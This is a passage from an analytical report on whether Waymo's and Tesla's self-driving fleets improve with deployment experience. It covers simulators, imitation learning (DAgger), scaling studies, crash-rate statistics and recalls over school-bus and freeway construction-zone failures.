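Waymo (2026) describes the company's newest simulator, the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data (laser measurements of distance) as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene by altering the simulated car's actions, rearranging the road and the other road users, or describing what they want in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a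 Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

This differs from a data engine that uses only its own fleet's data, because the videos cover events that no Waymo car has encountered. In the tail model, the knowledge in them would count as exposure gained without driving. Tesla has a similar tool. Elluswamy showed it altering an ordinary motorway recording so that the car in the next lane cut in, while the rest of the scene stayed the same.

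Simulation helps with the rope only if an engineer thinks to simulate one, which is unlikely without having seen the clip. An engineer who has seen it can generate a thousand ropes of different heights and colours, at night or in rain. These ropes must also look like real ones to the sensors. If they are slightly too thick, the software may pass every simulated test and still miss the next rope on the road.

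Companies publish little that would let outsiders judge this. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, another self-driving company, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on how closely simulated driving matches real driving. Waymo cites internal benchmarks for its simulator. Outsiders could learn little about ropes from even a very high average score, because common scenes make up most of the average. Waymo's post on its World Model gives no figure for how the model affects failures on the road.

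### Testing and releasing the new version

When Waymo tests retrained software in simulation, the Critic checks whether the flagged behaviour is gone. The safety review must then confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk", but Waymo's account of its data engine gives no thresholds for this, such as a maximum number of collisions with simulated ropes. Tesla keeps a database of old failures and replays them with new software. In the replay of the dog walker case, the newer version gave the pedestrian more room.

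Replaying the clip that prompted a fix is a sensible test for regressions, but it is an easy one, because the software may have learned only to stop for that rope on that street. A harder test would use clips of other ropes that the engineers had kept out of training, which requires having enough of those clips.

Waiting for a release also reduces the benefit of fleet data. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), slides by the company's head of machine-learning infrastructure, lists three key challenges, including shortening the delay before models learn from the latest driving data and identifying the most valuable data. Waymo evidently does not consider either problem solved.

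### How few sightings become lessons

The table uses invented probabilities to follow 1,000 encounters in which a car hits a rope. In the first case, the car detects the rope too late and brakes hard, which leaves a clear mark in the log. In the second, the failure leaves no such mark.

| Step | Chance if the car brakes hard | Left of 1,000 | Chance if the failure is silent | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
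| The company keeps the recording | 90% | 900 | 90% | 900 |
| A trigger fires or somebody reports it | 50% | 450 | 1% | 9 |
| Search and review select the clip | 50% | 225 | 50% | 4.5 |
| The clip gets the right label | 80% | 180 | 80% | 3.6 |
| Training and simulated variants give it enough weight | 50% | 90 | 50% | 1.8 |
| The new version passes its tests and goes out | 90% | 81 | 90% | 1.6 |

In the first case, only 8% of failures lead to a lesson, even though no single step looks disastrous. In the silent case, fewer than 2 in 1,000 do. Compared with what the tail model assumes, the fleet would need about 12 times as much driving in the first case and about 600 times as much in the silent case. Fixes that work only some of the time also increase the driving needed.

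Those multiples are too pessimistic for a failure that somebody has already spotted. After the first rope clip, engineers can train a trigger, search the old logs and generate variants, so later clips are more likely to be found. Finding the first one takes longest. With these numbers, about two hard-braking failures happen on average before one is flagged, compared with about 110 silent ones. The table also suggests that perfect labels would increase the number of lessons by a quarter, whereas raising the reporting rate for silent failures from 1% to 5% would multiply it by five.

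### Why good driving teaches little about recovery

Recordings of skilled drivers contain few examples of recovering from bad positions, though learning from them seems to avoid most of these losses, since good driving is plentiful and needs no failure to trigger an upload. Skilled drivers seldom get into such positions, so their recordings often show a car staying in the middle of a lane but rarely show it getting back there from the edge.

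Suppose that a system makes T decisions during a drive and, in situations like those in the recordings, has a probability ε of getting each one wrong. Its first mistake takes it somewhere the recordings do not cover. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining decision wrong. A mistake at the first decision costs T wrong decisions, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong decisions is therefore at most

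ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

If the system makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong, the limit is 4.5 wrong decisions for a 30-second drive and 450 for a five-minute drive. Making the drive ten times as long raises the limit by a factor of 100.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) presents a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The system first learns from an expert's demonstrations. It then drives while the trainers record the situations it reaches, and the expert marks the right action for each. The trainers add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain on everything and repeat. The system now learns from situations its own mistakes lead to. If it can recover from any mistake within u decisions, the expected number of wrong decisions is at most about εTu, which grows in proportion to the length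 of the drive. With u = 5, the limit for the five-minute drive is 1.5 wrong decisions instead of 450. The method did better than earlier ones at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

This is a strong argument for deployment experience specifically, rather than just more data. When a Tesla driver takes over, the recording shows a bad situation that the software created and how a human got out of it. Waymo's improved alternatives to flagged driving serve the same purpose, and the company can now draw them from far more fully autonomous mileage than manual mileage. But DAgger needs an expert who notices the mistake, so it doesn't help with failures that nobody notices. The linear limit also assumes that recovery is possible, so it doesn't help after a collision.

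### What more data has bought

CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes an estimate by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla's customers had driven nearly 6 billion miles with its self-driving software by the end of September 2025, and Elluswamy was citing more than 10 billion by June 2026. The published measurements don't support a threshold at that figure or any other. They show gradual curves and cover far less driving.

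The largest of these studies is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours of driving and trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each model received five seconds of history, including the road layout, the traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users, and predicted the movements of eight of those road users over the next 11 seconds. Prediction error fell as a power of the computing power used in training, with signs that it would eventually level off. The best model size for a given amount of computing power C grew as C^0.63, and the best number of training examples as C^0.44. Ten times the computing power thus calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as much data.

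The study also tested the models in 30-second closed-loop simulations. A model failed a scenario if it caused a collision or if its progress along the route differed greatly from the human driver's. Failures fell as computing power increased, which is encouraging because better open-loop predictions often don't lead to better driving. However, the failure count combines collisions with differences in progress, and Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of computing power is too narrow to establish a power law for failures. Because data, model size and computing power all grew together, the results also can't be used to calculate how many extra hours of data a given gain would require.

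Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, goes further. It takes the simulated result to suggest that more data and computing power can improve real-world driving, and says developers can begin to know "with certainty" that better and larger data and models will perform better. The study included no tests on real roads and used only recordings of human safety drivers, with no autonomous miles. The study is good evidence about the value of driving data, but it did not measure what Waymo gains from deployment.

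Naumann and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, give the clearest figures for data alone. They trained a model that goes directly from camera images to a planned path, on ten datasets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 hours. They measured how far the predicted position after three seconds was from where the human driver had actually gone. On a scale where the error at 16 hours is about 1, their fitted curve for x hours of data is

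error = 0.543 + 1.358 × x^(−0.396)

Each doubling of the data removes about 24% of the error above the floor of 0.543, and little of that error is left at 8,192 hours. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a further improvement of 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. At the average speed in their data, 273,000 hours is about 8 million miles, which a fleet driving two million miles a week would cover in about a month. The floor is a more serious obstacle than collecting the data, because according to the curve, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7% more.

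Part of that limit comes from the model rather than the data. A model with 31.5 million parameters needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the result that one with 18.4 million reached with 8,192. Forecasts also tend to underestimate how much data is needed. A curve fitted to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that the smaller model would reach its final error with 4,793 hours, but it needed 8,192.

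Naumann and colleagues also separated the results by manoeuvre:

| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Error with 8,192 hours | Hours the larger model needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.88 m | 2,970 |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.73 m | 2,597 |
| Changing lanes | 3.0% | 1.54 m | 1,815 |

The less common manoeuvres had larger errors, and lane changes improved more slowly than lane keeping as the data grew, with an exponent of 0.35 against 0.41. But lane changes and turns may just be harder to predict, and a manoeuvre that makes up 3% of driving is not rare for the purposes of this report. These results therefore don't establish a trend that extends to cases as rare as ropes.

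The closed-loop simulation used two motorway scenes with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane. The average distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area increased with up to 256 hours of data, then levelled off at around one kilometre. Neither a larger planning component nor altered training images increased it further. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the recovery problem and name DAgger as one possible remedy.

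NVIDIA's result probably differs from Waymo's for several reasons. Waymo's models received clean descriptions of the road and its users, while NVIDIA's had to interpret simulated camera images after training on real ones. Waymo's simulated car also compared 128 possible plans before each action, and each of its tests lasted only 30 seconds, which gave small errors less time to build up. Neither result settles what happens on real roads, but together they show that driving failures don't necessarily fall steadily when prediction error does.

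According to Baniodeh and colleagues, DriveGPT (Huang and colleagues, 2024) scaled a model much like Waymo's and found better scores at larger sizes, but limited computing power confined its search for the best balance of data and model size to a narrow range. Its evidence that the larger models drive well in closed loop is qualitative, so it provides no scaling exponent for failures and no estimate of the data needed to prevent them.

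None of the three provides a separate learning curve for rare scenarios. Waymo's closed-loop tests came closest because the researchers chose interesting and varied scenes, but they reported a single total for all the scenes. Baniodeh and colleagues mention that Zheng and colleagues (2024), using 30,000 hours of driving, made significant gains by increasing the share of long-tail scenarios. Baniodeh and colleagues leave open whether sampling harder scenes would let their own models learn more from less data.

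The missing measurement looks feasible. Xu and colleagues describe a dataset of 4,021 segments of rare driving, about 12 hours in total, already sorted into categories. Researchers could train models on increasing amounts of ordinary driving and plot the error for each category separately. They could then repeat this with a few examples of one category added to the training data, to see how many are needed to reduce that category's error and whether the other categories also improve.

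## Crash rates as driverless miles accumulated

Unlike the scaling studies, which measured prediction errors and simulated driving, crash records can in principle show what happens on the road as a fleet gains experience. Waymo publishes the most detailed ones. Its safety page reports the company's rider-only miles (miles driven with no human driver in the car) and compares its crashes over that distance with those of human drivers. The figures are strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, but much weaker evidence that the cars have become safer with experience.

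### What Waymo has published

Waymo reports three classes of crash: those that cause a serious injury or death, those in which an airbag opens in any vehicle, and those in which anyone reports an injury. It includes crashes that other drivers caused. The table gives the reduction compared with human drivers, its 95% confidence interval and the number of Waymo crashes, which is calculated from the published reductions. For example, "55 fewer" serious crashes and a 95% reduction imply that human drivers would have had 58 and Waymo had three. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly.

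| Release | Rider-only miles | Serious injury or worse | Airbag opened | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to September 2025 | 127.2 million | 90% (71–98%), 3 crashes | 82% (75–87%), 39 crashes | 81% (77–85%), 94 crashes |
| Waymo, to December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% (77–98%), 3 crashes | 83% (77–87%), 48 crashes | 82% (78–85%), 122 crashes |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | 220.6 million | 94% (82–99%), 3 crashes | 82% (77–86%), 66 crashes | 82% (79–85%), 156 crashes |
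| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% (85–99%), 3 crashes | 82% (77–85%), 80 crashes | 82% (79–85%), 183 crashes |

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the date of the first release. Waymo's researchers reported an earlier figure of 85% fewer serious crashes after 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports another earlier figure, a 91% reduction at nearly 100 million miles, along with 80% fewer injury crashes.

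### How the human benchmark works

The benchmark is an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), who work at Waymo, built it from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways.

It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A driverless car that collides with another car after 100 miles has done no worse than they did, yet it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

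Waymo then makes two adjustments. It weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely within and between cities. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* gives the example of downtown San Francisco, which has far more crashes per mile than the suburbs of Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the second adjustment, the benchmark for injury crashes would drop from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

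thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports that some safety advocates also question how Waymo presents its technology to the public. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than the average for careful drivers. Waymo concedes that the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

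The inclusion of older cars among the human-driven vehicles is a smaller problem for the comparison. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

The best outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. It used the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. Its injury-crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own figures. The advantage was smaller in San Francisco (35%), and in Austin Waymo's rate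 was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample there was small.

None of this shows that the cars have improved. A fleet that never improved would still avoid more crashes each year as it drove more miles. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevent a serious crash about every eight days, but that figure combines the human crash rate with Waymo's weekly mileage.

### Three serious crashes

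The reduction in serious crashes is the only one that has kept rising. It went from 92% to 94% between December 2025 and March 2026 because the number of serious crashes stayed at three while the number human drivers would have had over the same miles grew from 38 to 50. One more serious crash in those three months would have left the reduction at 92%.

The earlier releases show how much the estimated reduction in serious crashes depends on a few events. The reductions of 85% at 56.7 million miles and 91% at nearly 100 million miles each imply about two serious crashes. By 127.2 million miles there had been a third, and the reduction fell to 90%.

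The 144 million miles without another serious crash could still be a sign of progress. If the true crash rate had never changed, each of the three crashes would have had a 47% chance of falling within the first 127.2 million miles, and the chance of all three falling there would have been about one in ten. This suggests improvement, but researchers usually require a probability of one in twenty or less.

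The most recent count may also be too low. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether a crash was serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Reports on recent crashes have had the least time to arrive.

Waymo's latest result is 20 times fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, but because there were so few events, the interval runs from about 7 times to more than 90 times fewer. Even the lower end is a large improvement on human driving. However, Waymo's own rate could have halved or doubled over the period without a detectable change in the data.

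### What a clean record can prove

A simple rule shows how much a company can conclude from having no crashes at all. If cars crash at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of no crash in n miles is e^(−λn). This equals 5% when λn is about 3. After n miles without a crash, it is therefore possible to rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above

3 ÷ n

Waymo's latest release lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because it had none in any of them. The rule separates these identical results:

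| City | Miles without a serious crash | Highest plausible rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's safety record is much better than that of human drivers in Los Angeles and slightly better in Austin. In Atlanta, its cars could still be worse than human drivers. Waymo said in June that its cars had no serious crashes in their first 5.4 million miles there, while a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. However, a fleet only as safe as that driver would also have had none about 30% of the time.

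Comparing death rates takes much more driving. People in the United States drive close to 100 million miles between fatal crashes, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023). In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives their best-known result, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as people.

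Waymo's 271.3 million miles come very close to this distance, but a single death, whoever caused it, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. Waymo doesn't yet report fatal crashes separately, saying it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison.

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo's total covers many software versions, so the latest version has driven far fewer miles than the total.

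### Subtracting one release from the next

Waymo's published rates pool all its driverless miles, but subtracting each release's totals from the next release's gives the rate for each period. The table covers only the four cities that appear in every release, because Waymo first included Atlanta in March 2026, with all the miles it had driven there by then.

| Period | Miles | Serious crashes | Airbag crashes (per million miles) | Injury crashes (per million miles) | Human benchmark for injury crashes (per million miles) |
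|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2025 | 127.2 million | 3 | 39 (0.31) | 94 (0.74) | 4.0 |
| October–December 2025 | 43.6 million | 0 | 9 (0.21) | 28 (0.64) | 3.7 |
| January–March 2026 | 44.5 million | 0 | 17 (0.38) | 29 (0.65) | 3.6 |
| April–June 2026 | 47.5 million | 0 | 13 (0.27) | 25 (0.53) | 3.0 |

The rate of airbag crashes nearly doubles from one quarter to the next and then falls again, which is normal for counts this small. The last three periods together had 39 airbag crashes in 135.5 million miles, compared with 39 in the first 127.2 million, so the rate has hardly changed.

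Injury crashes fell 18%, from 0.74 to 0.60 per million miles. The 95% interval runs from a 39% fall to a 10% rise, so the drop could be due to chance.

Subtracting earlier totals from later ones works only if Waymo counted crashes the same way each time. An example on its safety page uses a figure of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. If that figure were comparable with the table, there would have been only five in the next 56 million miles, and the rate would have more than doubled in the following quarter. It seems more likely that Waymo counted crashes differently in the example and the table.

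#### How many crashes it takes to see an improvement

Suppose a fleet has N crashes in one period and its true crash rate then halves. In a second period with the same mileage, it should have about N/2. The expected difference is N/2, and the random variation in that difference has a standard deviation of √(1.5N). To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 95% confidence level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations:

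N/2 = 2.8 × √(1.5N), so N ≈ 47

The next table applies this to each class of crash, using Waymo's rates up to September 2025 and, for deaths, the human rate. Each distance would have to be driven twice, once before the improvement and once after.

| Class | Miles needed for 47 events | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 64 million | 4 months |
| Airbag | 153 million | 9 months |
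| Serious injury or worse | 2 billion | 10 years |
| Death, at the human rate | 4.3 billion | 21 years |

Waymo's injury rate has not halved, and the company has driven enough miles that a halving would have been detectable. The airbag figures also make a halving unlikely. Detecting a 20% fall would take about 350 crashes in the first period, but Waymo's four cities have had only 176 injury crashes altogether. Any trend in serious crashes will remain undetectable for years unless the fleet grows enormously.

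The earliest miles, when experience might have helped most, are the least informative. In its first million rider-only miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind a human driver would typically have reported. IIHS's figure for the roughly 50 million miles to the end of 2024 works out to 1.28 per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Two collisions in a million miles are compatible with any rate from 0.2 to 7 per million, so the lower later figure may not reflect an improvement.

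#### Comparing the record with the tail model

Under the tail model, if Waymo's driverless miles were its only source of experience and every crash were a fault that experience could remove, the average crash rate after September 2025 should have been about 59% lower than before at α = 2, 42% at α = 1.5 and 22% at α = 1.2. The 18% fall in injury crashes is closest to the prediction for α = 1.2.

That comparison is probably unfair to Waymo, because many of its crashes are not its fault. Human drivers cause most of its serious collisions, according to Understanding AI. Nearly half of its injury crashes are rear-end collisions, where its crash rate is only 48% lower than human drivers', compared with 96% lower at intersections. If four crashes in five were beyond the car's control, halving the rest would reduce the total by only 10%, and detecting that drop would take about 1,500 crashes in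 the first period. Waymo's own mistakes could therefore have become much rarer without a visible change in the total.

### What else changed along with the miles

Even a clear fall in the crash rate would not show that experience caused it, because the driving also changed. In San Francisco, for example, Waymo had 0.88 injury crashes per million miles up to September 2025 and 0.48 over the next nine months. That 45% fall would be statistically significant if San Francisco were the only city considered. But Waymo had meanwhile joined up its service across the Bay Area, and the human benchmark for the newer miles was 29% lower. After adjusting for the lower benchmark, the fall is about 23%, which could easily be chance.

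The change in the mix of cities would by itself have raised Waymo's overall injury crash rate. Phoenix, where Waymo has relatively few injury crashes per mile, went from 44% of the miles in the four cities to 24% in the latest quarter. If each city had kept its old rate, Waymo would have had about 106 injury crashes in the nine months after September 2025. It had 82, or 23% fewer.

Waymo's benchmark, which also adjusts for differences between neighbourhoods within each city, gives a much smaller improvement. Waymo had 18.6% as many injury crashes as human drivers would have had before October 2025 and 17.7% as many afterwards, a relative drop of 5%. This figure is also uncertain, because Waymo may have revised the benchmark between releases. Its human rate for serious crashes in Phoenix went from 0.12 per million miles to 0.10, back to 0.12 and then to 0.10 again. Whichever adjustment is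 used, the interval includes no change.

Several other changes could affect the trend:

- **Empty cars.** Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, so a growing share of empty miles would lower the injury rate without any better driving. It would not affect airbags, which open whether or not anyone is in the car. A small fall in injury crashes and almost none in airbag crashes is the pattern one would expect from this, although chance could produce it as well.
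- **Freeways and weather.** The benchmark covers surface streets, and Waymo says it has driven few freeway miles so far. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile, so adding them to the total would make the average look better. None of the five areas gets much snow, and a move to colder cities could have the opposite effect.
- **Hardware and software.** Waymo pools every generation of both. A better sensor could reduce crashes even if the company had learned nothing from its logs, and so could a better model trained on the same data.
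- **Remote assistance.** Cars can ask a human for help in unusual situations, and Waymo says this is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. More or better help would appear in the record as safer driving.
- **Counting rules.** In October 2024, Waymo started to include injuries of unknown severity that it found by reading the crash reports. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, and Waymo then dropped its comparison for property damage, as Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes.

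The change in NHTSA's rules affects news reports that count crashes of every kind. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. Any comparison with data from before June 2025 would show some fall in that rate because of the rule change, even if the cars drove exactly as before.

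The flat crash rate may still reflect substantial learning. Waymo stressed "consistency" in its June announcement while adding airports and a city with different road layouts, and without that learning the rate might have risen in these unfamiliar places. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require Waymo to run an old software version on the new streets or to publish crash rates by version for the same streets.

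### Tesla's much larger log

Elluswamy put the distance driven with Tesla's self-driving software at more than 10 billion miles by June 2026, which is about 37 times Waymo's driverless total. If the volume of logs predicted safety, Tesla should be far ahead. But Tesla's customers were supervising the software on those miles, and when a driver brakes in time to correct a mistake, no crash is recorded. The crash rate on supervised miles therefore reflects both the software and the driver, and can't show how often the software would crash alone.

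Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. Tesla must report the service's crashes but not its mileage, and IIHS says that Waymo is the only company that discloses its driverless mileage. In the IIHS data for 2021 to 2024, Cruise had 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police and Zoox had 10, but without mileage these counts can't be used to compare the companies' safety. Tesla's crash count has the same limitation, and it may also combine crashes on trips where an employee could step in with crashes on trips where nobody could.

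The order in which Waymo and Tesla removed their drivers is more informative than their crash counts. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had reached only its first million rider-only miles by early 2023. Tesla had billions of supervised miles when its robotaxi service started, but still put an employee in the car. Those miles were evidently not enough for Tesla to start without supervision, although Waymo had removed its drivers without nearly as many.

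Tesla's logs may still be useful. Tesla has chosen a harder problem than Waymo, because it relies mainly on cameras and wants its software to work almost anywhere, whereas Waymo also uses lidar and limits its cars to areas it has mapped. Comparing only two companies cannot separate the effect of the logs from the effects of sensors, maps and caution.

Tesla could provide much better evidence by publishing its driverless mileage. Given how often human drivers have airbag crashes in Waymo's cities, 1.9 million driverless miles without one would be enough to show that Tesla's cars have fewer of these crashes than people do. Showing the same for serious crashes would take about 14 million miles without one.

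## Driving failures that came back after a fix

Waymo's failures around school buses and in freeway construction zones both continued after the company had released a fix. Its recall reports on these failures, and on flooded roads, describe what went wrong and what the company changed, so they test more directly than crash rates whether experience removes a known failure. They can also cover incidents that crash figures omit, such as a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. A manufacturer must file a recall report with NHTSA when it finds a safety defect. For driving software, a recall usually means an over-the-air update, which the company may have installed before filing.

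### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a school bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm, according to NHTSA. The agency opened its investigation on 17 October.

Waymo's engineers found a cause the same month, while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. They blamed the release of 20 August, which had made some cars treat a loading school bus as a vehicle they were blocking. On 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and by 17 November every affected car had new software that no longer prioritised moving out of the way over staying stopped. That was eight weeks after the first event that Waymo links to the fault.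 In the meantime its cars had received 12 citations for the same behaviour.

The Austin Independent School District had counted 19 violations by 20 November, or 1.5 a week since the school year began. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, reports that five of these came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. In one case, a car drove on while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The five violations don't prove that the fix failed, because 5 November was the first day of the rollout and some cars may still have had the old software.

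The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day until it had solved the problem. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but said that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service. The recall was the formal filing for the update that the cars had already received in November, so counting the update and the recall as two failed attempts counts one fix twice.

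### Violations after the November update

In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests with two cars. According to the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, School Transportation News). By mid-January, the total number of violations had reached 24.

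Those four hours of tests with borrowed buses were unlikely to end the problem. Such tests can show how different lights and stop arms appear in sensor data, but they include little of the traffic around a real stop. Waymo would also have had to label the recordings, retrain the software and release it before any car in service drove differently.

The best-documented violation came on 12 January 2026. The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. According to the NTSB, four other cars had passed the bus by the time a remote worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No" to the car's prompt about active signals. The car then drove on. The November fix seems to have worked here, since the car stayed stopped until a person gave it the wrong information.

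The NTSB had not determined a probable cause, although School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) blames the worker. It was daylight and the weather was clear, and the car would not have needed to ask the worker if its software had reliably recognised the signals. Waymo has since worked with the district on tests to understand the lighting patterns of stop arms, which also suggests that recognition was part of the problem.

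Other violations seem to have had other causes. Hafezizadeh said that some cars did not stop before passing a bus. On 19 January, a Waymo car drove past a bus in the opposite lane while children waited to cross, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026). The fault in the recall affected cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then set off too early, so changing the priorities of a waiting car may not help when a car never slows down for the bus.

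Violations in Austin became less frequent, but the drop was too small to show that the fix worked and could easily be chance. There were five violations in the eight weeks after the district's letter. Excluding about three weeks of school holidays, that is one per school week, compared with 1.5 before.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

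### Whether the August release caused the problem

The August release probably doesn't explain every violation. Waymo referred to "increased rates," which implies that its cars had sometimes passed stopped buses before. The release may have made an existing problem worse. If so, undoing its effect would only return the failure rate to its earlier level, so some violations would be likely after November.

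Most American schools close in June and July, so a fleet meets far more stopped school buses in the autumn than in the summer. Violations per week would therefore have risen in August and September 2025 even without a new software release. Waymo may have avoided this problem by measuring violations per bus, but its recall report gives no figures.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suggested another cause to The Verge. She thinks the violations look like the result of a shift from separate modules with explicit safety rules towards end-to-end learning. A gradual shift could explain violations both before and after the August release. Waymo says it uses a mixture of the two approaches, and Cummings was judging from outside the company.

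The number of violations found in a city also depends on how much monitoring there is. Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The Verge suggests this is partly why most known cases are in Austin, and that similar ones may go unnoticed elsewhere.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on California highways without public passengers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that its cars entered construction zones 13 times the following spring. The first six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise signs closing the ramps and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

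On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, but does not say how many of the cars each cause applies to. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

The June fix dealt with both causes. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned works and allowed remote workers to help more if a car entered a zone. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. Unlike the school bus recall, this one covered software going back to March 2022, so Waymo was not attributing the fault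 to a recent release.

The failure returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The incidents included three cars entering a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

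California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban covers driverless testing as well as the public service (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*). Before returning to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

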